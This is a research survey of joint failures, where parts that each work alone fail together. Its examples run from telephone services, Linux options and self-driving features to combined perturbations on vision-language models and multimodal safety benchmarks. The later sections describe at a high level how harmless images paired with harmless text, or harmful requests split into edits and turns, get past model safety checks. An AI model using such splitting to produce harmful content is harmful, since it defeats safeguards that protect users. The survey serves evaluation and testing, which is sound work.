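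*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) compared ways to predict how many faults a set of tests will find. The researchers used eight programs and generated over 270,000 random sets of 2 to 50 tests. Five of the programs were command-line tools with 715 planted faults. The other three, including the Linux kernel, had 197 real faults that developers had confirmed and fixed.

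The share of three-way combinations that a set of tests covered was the best predictor of how many faults the tests found. On average, it accounted for about 59% of the variation in faults found, ranging from almost zero in some scenarios to about 95% in others. For the three programs with real faults, the range was 35% to 86%.

Qin and colleagues consider the result consistent with NIST's finding that three-way tests catch about 90% of faults. However, they explain the success of three-way coverage partly by how the measure behaves. Small test sets already cover nearly all single values and pairs, so those scores soon stop distinguishing good sets from bad ones. There are so many four-way combinations that every set covers only a small share. Three-way coverage falls between these extremes, so it could be the best predictor even if many faults required more than three conditions to coincide.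 Larger sets also tend to cover more combinations and find more faults, so part of the correlation may reflect their size.

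## Case reports of features that fail together

Unlike counts of triggering conditions, case reports show how parts that each work alone can fail together. In some of the clearest reports, every part met its own specification.

A *feature interaction* is behaviour that appears when two or more functions of a system are active together, but not when any one of them is active alone. Much of the early research was on telephone networks, which offer optional services that separate teams usually develop and test in isolation.

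### Two telephone services that conflict

Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, describe a conflict between two ordinary services. Alice has call screening, which stops her phone from reaching numbers on a list, and Carol is on the list. Bob has call forwarding, which sends his calls to Carol when his line is busy. Then:

1. Alice dials Bob. He isn't on her list, so the call goes through.
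2. Bob is already talking to someone else.
3. Bob's forwarding service redirects the call to Carol.
4. The network can connect Alice to Carol, which defeats the screening, or refuse, which defeats the forwarding.

Let F₁ be the screening service and φ₁ its specification, "Alice never reaches Carol". Let F₂ be the forwarding service and φ₂ its specification, "calls to Bob go to Carol when he is busy". Each service satisfies its own specification. An interaction occurs if the combined system, F₁ ⊕ F₂, fails to satisfy φ₁ and φ₂ together.

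The specifications contradict each other for this call, so better programming can't solve the problem. Somebody has to change one of the specifications, for example by forwarding Bob's calls to Carol unless the caller has screened her. The new rule is a joint condition on Alice's list and Bob's forwarding.

In other cases the specifications are compatible, but one service removes information that another needs. In an example from *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), Carol blocks calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding service replaces her number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for the part of the call from him to Carol. Carol's phone rings because the call seems to come from Bob.

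Sometimes call-forwarding settings don't determine where a call should go. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol. But if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone. The forwarding settings are identical, so no rule that uses only those settings can handle both situations. A correct rule would also need to use the reason for the forwarding.

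### Linux bugs that need a combination of options

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than ten thousand build options, and each valid combination produces a different program. *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski) collects bugs that occur only with some choices of options.

The researchers started in 2014 with over 400,000 recorded code changes. They used keyword searches to find changes that concerned options and seemed to fix bugs. They then read the candidates, giving low priority to very complex ones, and stopped at 42 bugs, when the sample was varied enough to answer their questions. Finding and analysing these bugs took several person-months.

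One of the bugs was in a hardware driver that stored the address of some data it needed. The address started out empty, and the line that filled it in was included only when an option called OF_IRQ was on. With the driver on and OF_IRQ off, the kernel tried to use the empty address and crashed. Testing the driver with OF_IRQ on, or a kernel without the driver, would not have revealed the bug.

*Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) extended the collection to 98 bugs by adding one from Linux and 55 from three other programs: the Apache web server, the BusyBox set of Unix tools, and Marlin, which controls 3D printers. Of the 98 bugs, 57 needed particular settings of at least two options, and 22 of those needed three to five.

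The effects included crashes, memory leaks and wrong output, and one bug could let an attacker run commands. The compiler would have reported 42 of the 98 bugs if anyone had compiled the right combination of options, though seven of those were only unused code. All 42 had entered the official code, presumably because neither the code's author nor the reviewer had tried that combination. In Linux, 30 bugs involved an option defined in a different part of the kernel from the bug, and most Linux developers work on only one part.

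The researchers warn against drawing statistical conclusions from the collection. Like the Mozilla sample, it contains only bugs that somebody had fixed, so it probably favours simple ones.

It did suggest a way to test with relatively few combinations of options, though. Turning on every option at once would have exposed 20 of the original 42 bugs. Turning off one option at a time, with all the others on, would have exposed 40. The team devised this "one-disabled" method after seeing those bugs, so the 55 from the other programs are a fairer test. The method would have caught 53 of them.

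### How many bugs a sample of combinations finds

The one-disabled method did less well on a larger collection of faults. In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) used 135 known faults from 24 programs, including 30 of the original Linux bugs. They checked whether each method's sample included a combination that would expose each fault. One-disabled caught about 80% of the faults. It misses any fault that requires two options to be off while others are on.

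The table shows the trade-off between finding more faults and testing fewer combinations. The last column divides the faults found by the average number of combinations tested per file.

| Method | Combinations per file | Faults found, out of 135 | Faults per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on, then everything off | 1.3 | about 106 | about 82 |
| Random | 2.6 | 124 | 48 |
| All pairs, plus one-disabled | 3.5 | 131 | 37 |
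| All pairs, plus one-disabled and one-enabled | 5.3 | 134 | 25 |
| All six-way combinations | 10 | 135 | 13.5 |

The simplest method found about six times as many faults per combination as the most thorough one, but it missed about 29. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of the missed faults.

These results also depend on favourable assumptions. Medeiros and colleagues treated the options as independent and considered only those named in each source file. But Linux has 293,826 rules about which options can go together. When the team applied them, the software for generating three-way samples ran out of memory on a machine with 120 GB. A pairwise sample was possible, but the tool couldn't guarantee that it covered every valid pair, and the sample missed faults that true pairwise coverage would have caught.

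The same faults also appeared to depend on more options when the researchers took more of the system into account. Linux and BusyBox include some files only when certain options are on. Once the researchers counted those options as conditions too, the share of faults recorded as depending on a single option fell from 40% to 17%.

Checking a method against known faults can't show how many unknown faults it misses. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every combination of options in JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, in *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017). Setting up the tests took eight person-months, and running all 26,256 combinations took 4,376 hours of computing time.

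More than a third of the combinations, 9,376, failed to compile or build. The testing environment caused 242 of these failures, and six faults caused the rest. Five of the faults needed two options together, and one needed four. The most damaging fault broke 3,519 combinations and occurred whenever the MariaDB database was used with the Gradle build tool.

With the full results available, the team could measure exactly what smaller samples would have found:

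| Sample | Combinations tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own choice | 12 | 0 |
| Every single option | 8 | 2 |
| One-disabled | 34 | 2.4 on average |
| All pairs | 41 | 5 |
| All three-way combinations | 126 | 6 |
| All four-way combinations | 374 | 6 |

The three-way sample happened to include the four-option fault. The one-disabled method did poorly, probably because many JHipster options are alternatives. For example, an application uses one main database, so nobody can turn on all the databases except one.

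Most surprisingly, the developers' tests missed all six faults. They had chosen 12 combinations to represent the whole range and tested them after every change for several weeks. Twelve combinations picked at random would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all six. Developers may tend to choose combinations they already know how to make work, and such tests would be poor evidence about the other combinations.

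### Conflicting commands in a car

A failed build is easy to notice and harms nobody directly, but driver-assistance features can conflict while the car is moving. For instance, cruise control may call for acceleration to keep up with the car ahead while pedestrian protection calls for braking. Each command can be reasonable for that feature's task, but the car can't carry out both.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for conflicts between features in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. The system's four features were cruise control, emergency braking, pedestrian protection and traffic-sign recognition. A separate component combined their commands into one command for the brakes and throttle.

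The researchers ran simulated traffic scenarios and repeatedly altered them, favouring those that came close to breaking a safety requirement and those in which the combining component overrode a feature and made the car less safe. This search found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches that aimed only to cover the code or only to cause failures. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures were real faults that they had not found by analysing the features and their requirements.

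*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, published by the same group in 2020, presents a method for repairing these failures automatically. The method adjusts thresholds in the rules that combine the features, or changes the order in which those rules apply, and leaves the features themselves unchanged. It resolved the failures in both systems in less than 16 hours. However, a repair that passes a set of simulated scenarios could still cause a conflict in a scenario outside that set.

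### Was the Tempe crash a joint failure?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). The car was then roughly 110 m away and, under the braking formula, needed about 45 m to stop.

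Several things went wrong between detection and impact. They differ in whether a reviewer should have accepted them separately:

| Condition | Acceptable alone? |
|---|---|
| The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | no |
| It discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict her path | no |
| The operator was looking at a phone | no |
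| The system waited one second before responding to an emergency | only if someone else was ready to brake |
| Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving | only if something else did the same job |

The crash therefore mainly involved several faults that were each unacceptable alone. Separate checks on the software and the operator should have caught the first three. Even when an accident requires several conditions to coincide, some of them may be unsafe on their own.

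Uber relied on the operator to intervene, which made the delay and the disabled built-in braking easier to justify, but each removed a protection against the operator's inattention. In simulations by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A joint rule could have allowed Uber to disable the built-in braking only when another safeguard was working.

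Uber had turned them off partly to prevent a feature interaction. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brake controller had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands.

### Remedies that cause new interactions

*Mutual exclusion*, allowing only one of two features to operate at a time, removes a conflict between them but also removes the protection the disabled feature provided. The Linux driver described earlier had a similar problem. A developer had made the driver depend on another option, apparently to fix a failed build, and this had side effects. The later repair removed the dependency and changed when the driver's data was set up.

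A priority rule keeps both features available and determines which one operates. Zave gives the example of a phone with several responses to a busy line, such as forwarding the call or offering voice mail. If two are enabled, the network uses the one with the higher priority. The other doesn't operate, even though it should according to its own description. The rule resolves the conflict by creating an interaction, which may be what the customer wants, but nobody could predict it from the description of the lower-priority feature alone.

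*Arbitration* leaves the choice to a separate component, such as the one that combined the commands in the self-driving system. Some researchers have proposed that telephone networks use "feature managers" that look up each pair of services in a table. With 100 services, the table needs 4,950 entries, and it still can't record a conflict that arises only when three services are active together. Calder and colleagues point out that the manager also needs detailed information about every new service, which is hard to get when competing companies supply the services.

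A manager can instead intervene whenever two services try to handle the same event. This requires no table, but it could miss the conflict between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding, because those services act at different stages of the call. In other designs, the services exchange proposals until they find an outcome that satisfies both, though this often requires changing the network.

Many proposed methods for resolving conflicts during a call simply end the call. Calder and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a single call is cheap and ending it will at most annoy the users. A car travelling at 30 m/s has no similarly harmless way to stop.

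Preventing every interaction would also remove useful ones. If Bob's phone directory lists Alice's number under her name, the directory can change what caller ID displays when she calls. Zave stresses that engineers need to allow such interactions while preventing harmful ones.

### Certifying the whole aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems* that engineers can usually predict how a system will behave from its parts, but that this isn't reliable enough for safety. When a safety property fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction between parts. Regulators therefore need to consider the components together in a particular aircraft.

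Rushby distinguishes interactions along an unexpected path from unexpected behaviour along a known path. Aircraft designers control the first kind by *partitioning*. An autopilot and a flight management system once had separate computers, so a fault in one couldn't damage the other's calculations. Modern aircraft often run such functions on shared computers, with software and network hardware that keep them apart as if each had its own machine.

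Partitioning can prove that information doesn't pass between two components. When components are supposed to exchange information, it can't prove that the information is correct, so a faulty autopilot can still send bad data through an approved connection.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* addresses this second problem with a way to make separate checking sound. One team proves that component A guarantees property p if its surroundings provide property q, and another proves that component B guarantees q if its surroundings provide p. Under certain technical conditions, A and B together guarantee both p and q.

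Those conditions matter because the argument is circular. If A were required to behave correctly only while B did, and B only while A did, both could fail from the start without violating either requirement. A standard solution is to require each component to behave correctly at the start and to continue until after the other has failed, so that neither can fail first.

In the braking example, the team responsible for driving could prove that the car always keeps a gap of at least v + v²/16 metres to a stationary obstacle, and that this is enough if the brakes provide 8 m/s². The brake team could prove that the brakes provide this on a dry road. Comparing the two proofs would show that nobody has covered rain. Each team can check its own part separately, but the safety condition still relates speed, gap and braking. The method makes the teams write down this joint condition where their components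 meet, rather than splitting it into separate constraints on each variable.

Rushby says that teams often develop components without knowing what they will connect to, so matching one component's assumptions to another's guarantees would take luck or unusual foresight. He suggests working out the weakest assumptions under which each component does its job, using software that searches for ways the component could fail.

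He demonstrates this on a common safety device in which two identical processors receive the same input and a checker shuts the device down if their answers differ. Two faulty processors could obviously agree on the same wrong answer. The search also found a less obvious failure in which both processors work perfectly. The part that distributes the input sends each processor a different wrong value, and the two values happen to produce the same answer, so the checker accepts it.

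Analysts often replace the real calculation with a simple one, such as adding 1 to the input. That would have hidden this failure, because two different inputs could then never give the same answer. Once the failure was known, it was easy to prevent by comparing the inputs as well as the answers. That change doesn't help if the distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors, so users of the device still have to show that this won't happen.

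## Experiments that combine disturbances to an AI model's input

An AI model that answers questions about photographs may answer correctly when the photograph is blurred or the question is misspelled, but incorrectly when both happen at once. In one large experiment, two models answered hundreds of questions correctly under each change separately, but got more than a quarter of those questions wrong under some combination of the same changes. Each combination caused errors so rarely that it barely affected the models' average scores.

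### Running every combination

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions about images from three public collections. They changed each image in five ways: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. They also changed the text of each question in five ways: typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, confused characters, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters. They applied each change at four strengths, which gave 20 altered versions of every image and 20 of every question. Each question therefore had 441 tests: 400 that changed both the image and the text, 40 that changed only one of them, and the unchanged original. They ran four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on all the tests and collected 2,646,000 answers.

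The character substitutions imitate mistakes by software that reads printed text, such as a 3 in place of an e. To preserve the meaning, the editing program did not change numbers, negations, directions, question words or any word shorter than four letters. Two people checked 300 edited questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" for the original input, for the image with the mildest blur, and for the question with the second level of confused characters. Given the same blurred image and edited question together, it answered "Brown". The model also passed the other 38 tests of individual changes and all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, but it failed on four combinations of blur and confused characters.

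The table covers only questions on which a model passed the original and all 40 separate tests.

| Model | Questions passed | Combined tests failed | Questions with at least one failed combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.0% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 0.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.4% | 25.8% |

The last two columns differ so much because each question had 400 chances to fail. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures were concentrated in 155 questions, an average of about seven each. If failures had occurred at random at the same rate, about 87% of its questions would have had at least one.

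### Discovery and residual failure

Few testers could afford 400 combinations per question, so Wan and Wang measured what a smaller set would miss. They call a question *affected* if it passes the original and all the separate tests but fails at least one of the 400 combinations. For any smaller set of combinations,

discovery = affected questions that fail a test in the set / all affected questions

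residual failure = affected questions that pass the whole set / all questions that pass the whole set.

Discovery measures how well the set finds problems, and residual failure measures how much a pass can be trusted. Calculating either requires the results of all 400.

An obvious small test set pairs each kind of image change with each kind of question change at full strength, which takes 25 tests. These tests caught 92 of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions, a discovery rate of 59%. Of the 448 questions that passed all 25 tests, 63 failed under other combinations, a residual failure rate of 14.1%. For Qwen3-VL, the discovery rate was 63% and the residual failure rate was 11.4%. A set of 100 combinations, with the image and question changes always at equal strength, still had residual failure rates of 8.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.0% for Qwen3-VL.

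A model can handle a question under the strongest changes and fail on it under milder ones. Checking the worst corner was enough for the braking rule only because danger there increases steadily in each direction. Here the editing program made each version from scratch, so the strongest misspellings may fall on different words from the milder ones, and one level of the brightness change may lighten an image while the next darkens it. For Qwen2.5-VL, pairing the strongest image changes with the second-strongest question changes exposed more than half of the affected questions that the 25 strongest combinations had missed.

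### Choosing 25 tests

Wan and Wang then compared several ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. They skipped any combination that produced an input the model had already seen, which can happen when an edit leaves a short question unchanged. Skipping these repeats is why the strongest-first order does a little better here than the fixed set of 25 did.

| Method | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
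|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did poorly because they treated the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of question change and its strength as four separate variables. They covered every pair of values, but this tested blur and confused characters together only once, at one of their 16 possible combinations of strengths. A claim to have "tested all pairs" could also mean that a tester treated the finished image and the finished question as just two variables, which would require all 400 tests.

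For the learned order, the researchers ranked the combinations by how often they had caused failures in the other models, on different images. With only ten tests per question, testing in this order found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. But even with 25 tests, the residual failures were 7.5% and 6.5%. The ranking also required complete results from three other models, which took over 320,000 queries, so it is useful mainly to someone who already has those results.

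### Interaction or extra chances to fail?

There were ten times as many combined tests as separate ones, and running more tests of any kind catches more questions. The 40 separate tests had already caught half of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form, and 42% of Qwen3-VL's. Another 400 separate tests, with new blurs and new misspellings, would probably have caught more. Wan and Wang didn't run these extra tests, so nobody knows how many of the 155 affected questions the tests would have caught.

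The size of the gap depends on the number of tests. Three kinds of change to the image and three to the question give 144 combinations, which exposed an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions instead of 28.7%. A larger collection of changes would presumably expose more than 28.7%.

Still, each failure needed both the image change and the wording change, because the model had already handled each one separately. It remains unclear whether the two changes interfere with each other or each moves the model part of the way towards a mistake.

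Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) tried to separate these cases in *VLTest*. In one of their examples, a model correctly said that some donuts were brown. It gave the same answer after a slight change to their shading, and after a rewording of the question from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" With both changes together, it said "yellow".

For models that reveal their scores, the researchers calculated a *margin*, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer. If the two changes simply add up, the margin with both should be

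margin with the image changed + margin with the question changed − original margin.

Suppose the original margin is 3 and each change alone reduces it to 1. The model passes both separate tests, but the predicted margin for the combination is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model should fail the combined test. Duan and colleagues call this an *additive failure*. If each change alone reduced the margin only to 2, the predicted margin would be 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and a model that still failed would show an *interaction failure*.

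Of the 84,768 failures that could be classified, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interactions. The two changes together usually did somewhat less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The models and changes were different from those in *M³-Test*, so the proportions may not carry over. But they suggest that most such failures come from small effects adding up on questions the model barely got right.

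An additive failure is still a joint failure, like the overload of a shared power supply, but it should be easier to anticipate. A tester who can see the model's scores could look for questions whose margins shrink when each disturbance is tested separately, and try combinations on those questions first.

### Noise, grading and unfair questions

To check whether some failures were accidents of a particular run, Wan and Wang reran all the combined tests that the two Qwen models had failed and an equal number that they had passed. About 90% of the failures recurred. Qwen2.5-VL failed again at least once on 97% of its affected questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on 95%. Only 0.27% of Qwen2.5-VL's passes and 0.64% of Qwen3-VL's became failures.

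Even those low rates would produce roughly one to three new failures per question over 400 combinations. The passes in the rerun all came from questions that already had a failure, so the rerun doesn't show how many of the apparently safe questions would fail on a second attempt.

Grading is another source of error, since a small model from the same family as Qwen3-VL judged most of the answers that didn't match a reference exactly. The researchers reviewed by hand 71 failures from questions with only one failed combination, where a single grading mistake would change the result. They kept 63 (89%) as failures under the original labels, and 57 (80%) after settling disputes about synonyms, reference answers and format. Even if every question with only one failure were excluded, about 22% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions and 20% of Qwen3-VL's would still be affected.

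A combination can also change the correct answer, in which case the model may be right to change its reply. Duan and colleagues found this in 8.3% of their suspected joint failures, even though neither change alone had altered the answer. Two inputs that are harmless separately can also have a harmful meaning together. Wan and Wang checked the meaning of a sample of edited questions, but not of every image and question together.

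Combining disturbances may also degrade the input too much for anybody to use. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, searched for changes that made four models give the wrong locations for objects in images. In several of their setups, changing both the image and the instructions caused at least as many failures as changing only one, with smaller edits to each. People judged the altered inputs understandable enough for the task in only 60–76% of assessments, depending on the model, but they still located the objects more accurately than the models did.

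All the models in *M³-Test* are small by current standards. Duan and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which had 20–29% fewer joint failures than the 8-billion-parameter version, so size seems to help without solving the problem. They found joint failures in two commercial models as well, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though neither is close to today's best.

These experiments measure how reliably a model answers. A wrong answer is not dangerous in itself, and mistaking black for brown usually harms nobody. The results are evidence that separate tests can miss joint failures, but the experiments do not examine what someone would do with the answers or how often those failures would cause harm.

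### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

Other researchers have had some success in predicting the effect of combinations without running them. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's robustness to a combination of disturbances as the share of a data set that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose one disturbance leaves the model right on 90% of inputs, a second on 80% and a third on 70%. If they act independently, all three together should leave it right on

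0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about half.

A tester can check whether disturbances act independently by running every pair and comparing the results with the products of the single scores. A chi-square test then shows whether the differences are too large to be sampling error. If every pair passes, the researchers assume that all three disturbances are likely to be independent under realistic conditions, but passing every pair doesn't guarantee this. In the four safe positions of the three-switch heater, any two switches look independent, yet together they determine the third.

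Since disturbances often aren't independent, *TestifAI* also trains a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. With three disturbances at six levels each, including "none", there are 216 combinations. The forest learns from the 91 with at most two active disturbances and predicts results for the 125 with three.

The team tried this on five fairly small tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. The overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model. It was less accurate in the hardest region, where all three disturbances were at level 3 or higher and the forest's training data included none of the combinations. The error in that region reached 11 percentage points on one task.

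The researchers warn that the method may misjudge effects that don't show up in pairs. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of damaging text, images and sound didn't simply add up, and depended on the model as well as on how many inputs were damaged. In *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), the group behind *TestifAI* ran all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances on image, language and programming tasks to find those that caused the most errors for a given similarity to the original input. These had one to four active disturbances, so a search limited to single disturbances would have missed some of the worst realistic cases.

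### Why averages can be right and particular inputs wrong

*TestifAI* predicts how many inputs will fail under a given combination of disturbances, while *M³-Test* checks whether each question fails under any combination. The accuracy of *TestifAI* therefore doesn't conflict with the gaps in *M³-Test*.

Wan and Wang illustrate the difference with four questions, one change to the image and one change to the wording:

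| Question | Image changed | Wording changed | Both changed, model A | Both changed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only question 1 passes both separate tests, so a tester would have accepted only that question. When both changes are present, model A answers it correctly and model B gets it wrong. The averages don't distinguish the models because model B's failure on question 1 is offset by its correct answer to question 2, which it got wrong when only the wording was changed.

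The average accuracies in *M³-Test* are close to what independent changes would produce. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.47% of the original questions correctly and 69.38% with one change, so one change preserved 97.1% of its accuracy. If two changes acted independently, the second would preserve 97.1% of what remained, giving an accuracy of 67.35%. The measured accuracy was 67.28%. For the other three models, the same calculation comes within 0.13 percentage points of the measured accuracy. From these averages alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the combined tests revealed nothing new.

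Yet 155 of the 540 questions that had passed every separate test failed under some combination. Their 1,111 failures among 600,000 combined tests lowered the average by only 0.19 percentage points. An error of a few points in a predicted average is small for *TestifAI*'s purpose, but it is many times larger than this drop and could hide all these failures.

The forest receives only the strengths of the disturbances, so it predicts the same chance of failure for every image under a given combination. A better forest with the same inputs wouldn't fix this. To predict which images will fail, the forest would need information that distinguishes them, such as the margins in *VLTest*.

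Other researchers have also looked at individual inputs rather than averages. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) call a question visually stable if the model gives the same answer after every harmless change to the image, and textually stable if it does so after every harmless change to the wording. In *M³-Test*, the question about the black object passed both kinds of test but failed when the image and wording changed together. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) compared how eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded to different phrasings of the same request. They argue that a model's average can stay the same while its behaviour on individual requests changes considerably, because successes on some phrasings offset failures on others.

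Testing combined changes matters when a company replaces one model with another. Qwen3-VL scored higher on average than Qwen2.5-VL on the original questions, the separate tests and the combined tests. But of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in all 441 tests, Qwen3-VL failed at least one test on 78. On 36 of those 78, Qwen3-VL passed the original and every separate test, and failed only when the changes were combined.

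## Safety benchmarks of harmless images paired with harmless text

A photo of a red traffic light is harmless, and so is the question "Can I cross now?", but together they call for a warning. The correct answer depends on the combination, unlike in the tests with blur and misspellings, where the correct answer stayed the same but the model stopped giving it. Models that accept both images and text often get such pairs wrong, usually despite detecting the dangerous detail, but the measured failure rate depends heavily on how researchers grade the answers.

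*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of a red light paired with the question "Can I cross now?" The example fails the swap test because this dangerous pair can be made by swapping the questions between two harmless ones, "Can I cross now?" with a green light and "What colour is the light?" with a red one. A filter that checks the image and the text separately must either allow the dangerous pair or block a harmless one.

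### Hateful Memes

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020), from Facebook AI, introduced an early benchmark for this problem. It gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is kind over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk.

The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups. They discarded anything containing a slur, because a slur is hateful regardless of the picture. Annotators rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock photos and rated them. For each hateful meme, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or the caption that would make it harmless. The finished set has 10,000 memes.

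These harmless variants limit the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the caption or only the picture. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, and 20% are harmless variants that keep a hateful meme's caption but change its picture. If each variant has its own hateful partner in the test set, a caption-only classifier must get one of the two wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. The same limit applies to a picture-only classifier, because another 20% of the memes keep a hateful meme's picture but change its caption.

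The original scores were well below that limit:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Picture only | about 53% |
| Caption only | 62.8% |
| Best model using both | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

The best model scored less than seven points higher than a text-only model. A competition the same year attracted 3,173 participants, but the third-placed entry, *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), reports that accuracy was still clearly below that of humans. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers made the final test harder by adding harmless variants that a particular model had misclassified. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still uses the benchmark, testing recent vision-language models on 500 of the memes.

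### Safe inputs, unsafe outputs

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, tests whether a model gives a safe answer to an image combined with text, whereas Hateful Memes tests whether it can label the combination. The paper's benchmark, SIUO, has 269 cases covering nine areas, including self-harm, crime and privacy.

People wrote 167 of the cases. They either imagined a dangerous situation and searched for a picture of it, or found an everyday photo and wrote a question that made the combination dangerous. The other 102 came from GPT-4o, which produced 1,019 candidate questions for 2,000 images. A text-only safety check removed 55 of the questions, and human reviewers rejected most of the rest.

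Of the 15 models tested on the human-written cases, GPT-4V did best, giving safe answers 53.3% of the time. Thirteen models scored below 50%. The paper gives no comparable score for people answering the same questions.

Some open models do no better two years later. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers in 46.7% of SIUO cases and Gemma-3-12B in 68.9%. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers in 54.5% of cases.

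The HoliSafe benchmark sorts its cases by whether the image and the text are each unsafe on their own. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 57% of the cases where both were harmless on their own. It failed less often when the text was harmful, on 33% of cases with a harmless image and 27% with a harmful one.

### Why GPT-4o scores 51% on one test and 93% on another

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, which has a category that pairs safe images with safe text. The paper extends SIUO to build the category's 314 cases, but models score far higher on them than on SIUO. GPT-4o was safe in 92.7% of cases, compared with 50.9% of SIUO's human-written cases. Gemini 2.5 was safe in 90.8% and explicitly refused in only 13.1%.

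Improvements to the models can't explain most of this gap, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 92.4% on Uni-SafeBench while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.3% on SIUO. The added cases may be easier, as SIUO's own AI-assisted cases were for Gemini 1.5, which responded safely to 74.5% of them and 52.1% of the human-written ones.

Grading probably matters more. SIUO's automatic grader receives a written warning about the danger and a reference answer for each case. Uni-SafeBench counts any harmless reply as safe, even a vague or irrelevant one that contains no refusal. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, which had no safety training, was safe in 88.5% of cases where both image and text were harmless, while refusing in 0.6%. When the image was harmful, it was safe in only 33.4%. *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 test prompts whose full danger is clear only when image and text are combined, describes some models as safe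 "by accident" because they fail to understand the prompts.

A model can therefore score 93% and still miss many of the dangers. The score means that its replies rarely did harm, but a user who needed a warning may not have received one.

### Combining images and editing in steps

Some models now produce images as well as text, so harmless parts can combine in more ways. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such models on 6,802 cases. They turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful images into four tasks: a single written request, an edit to one image, a combination of several images, and a series of edits over several turns. They also turned each of 1,226 descriptions of harmful text into three tasks.

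The intended result is the same in every version, so differences between tasks show the effect of splitting up the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs for the models that could do all four image tasks.

| Model | Written request | One edit | Several images | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
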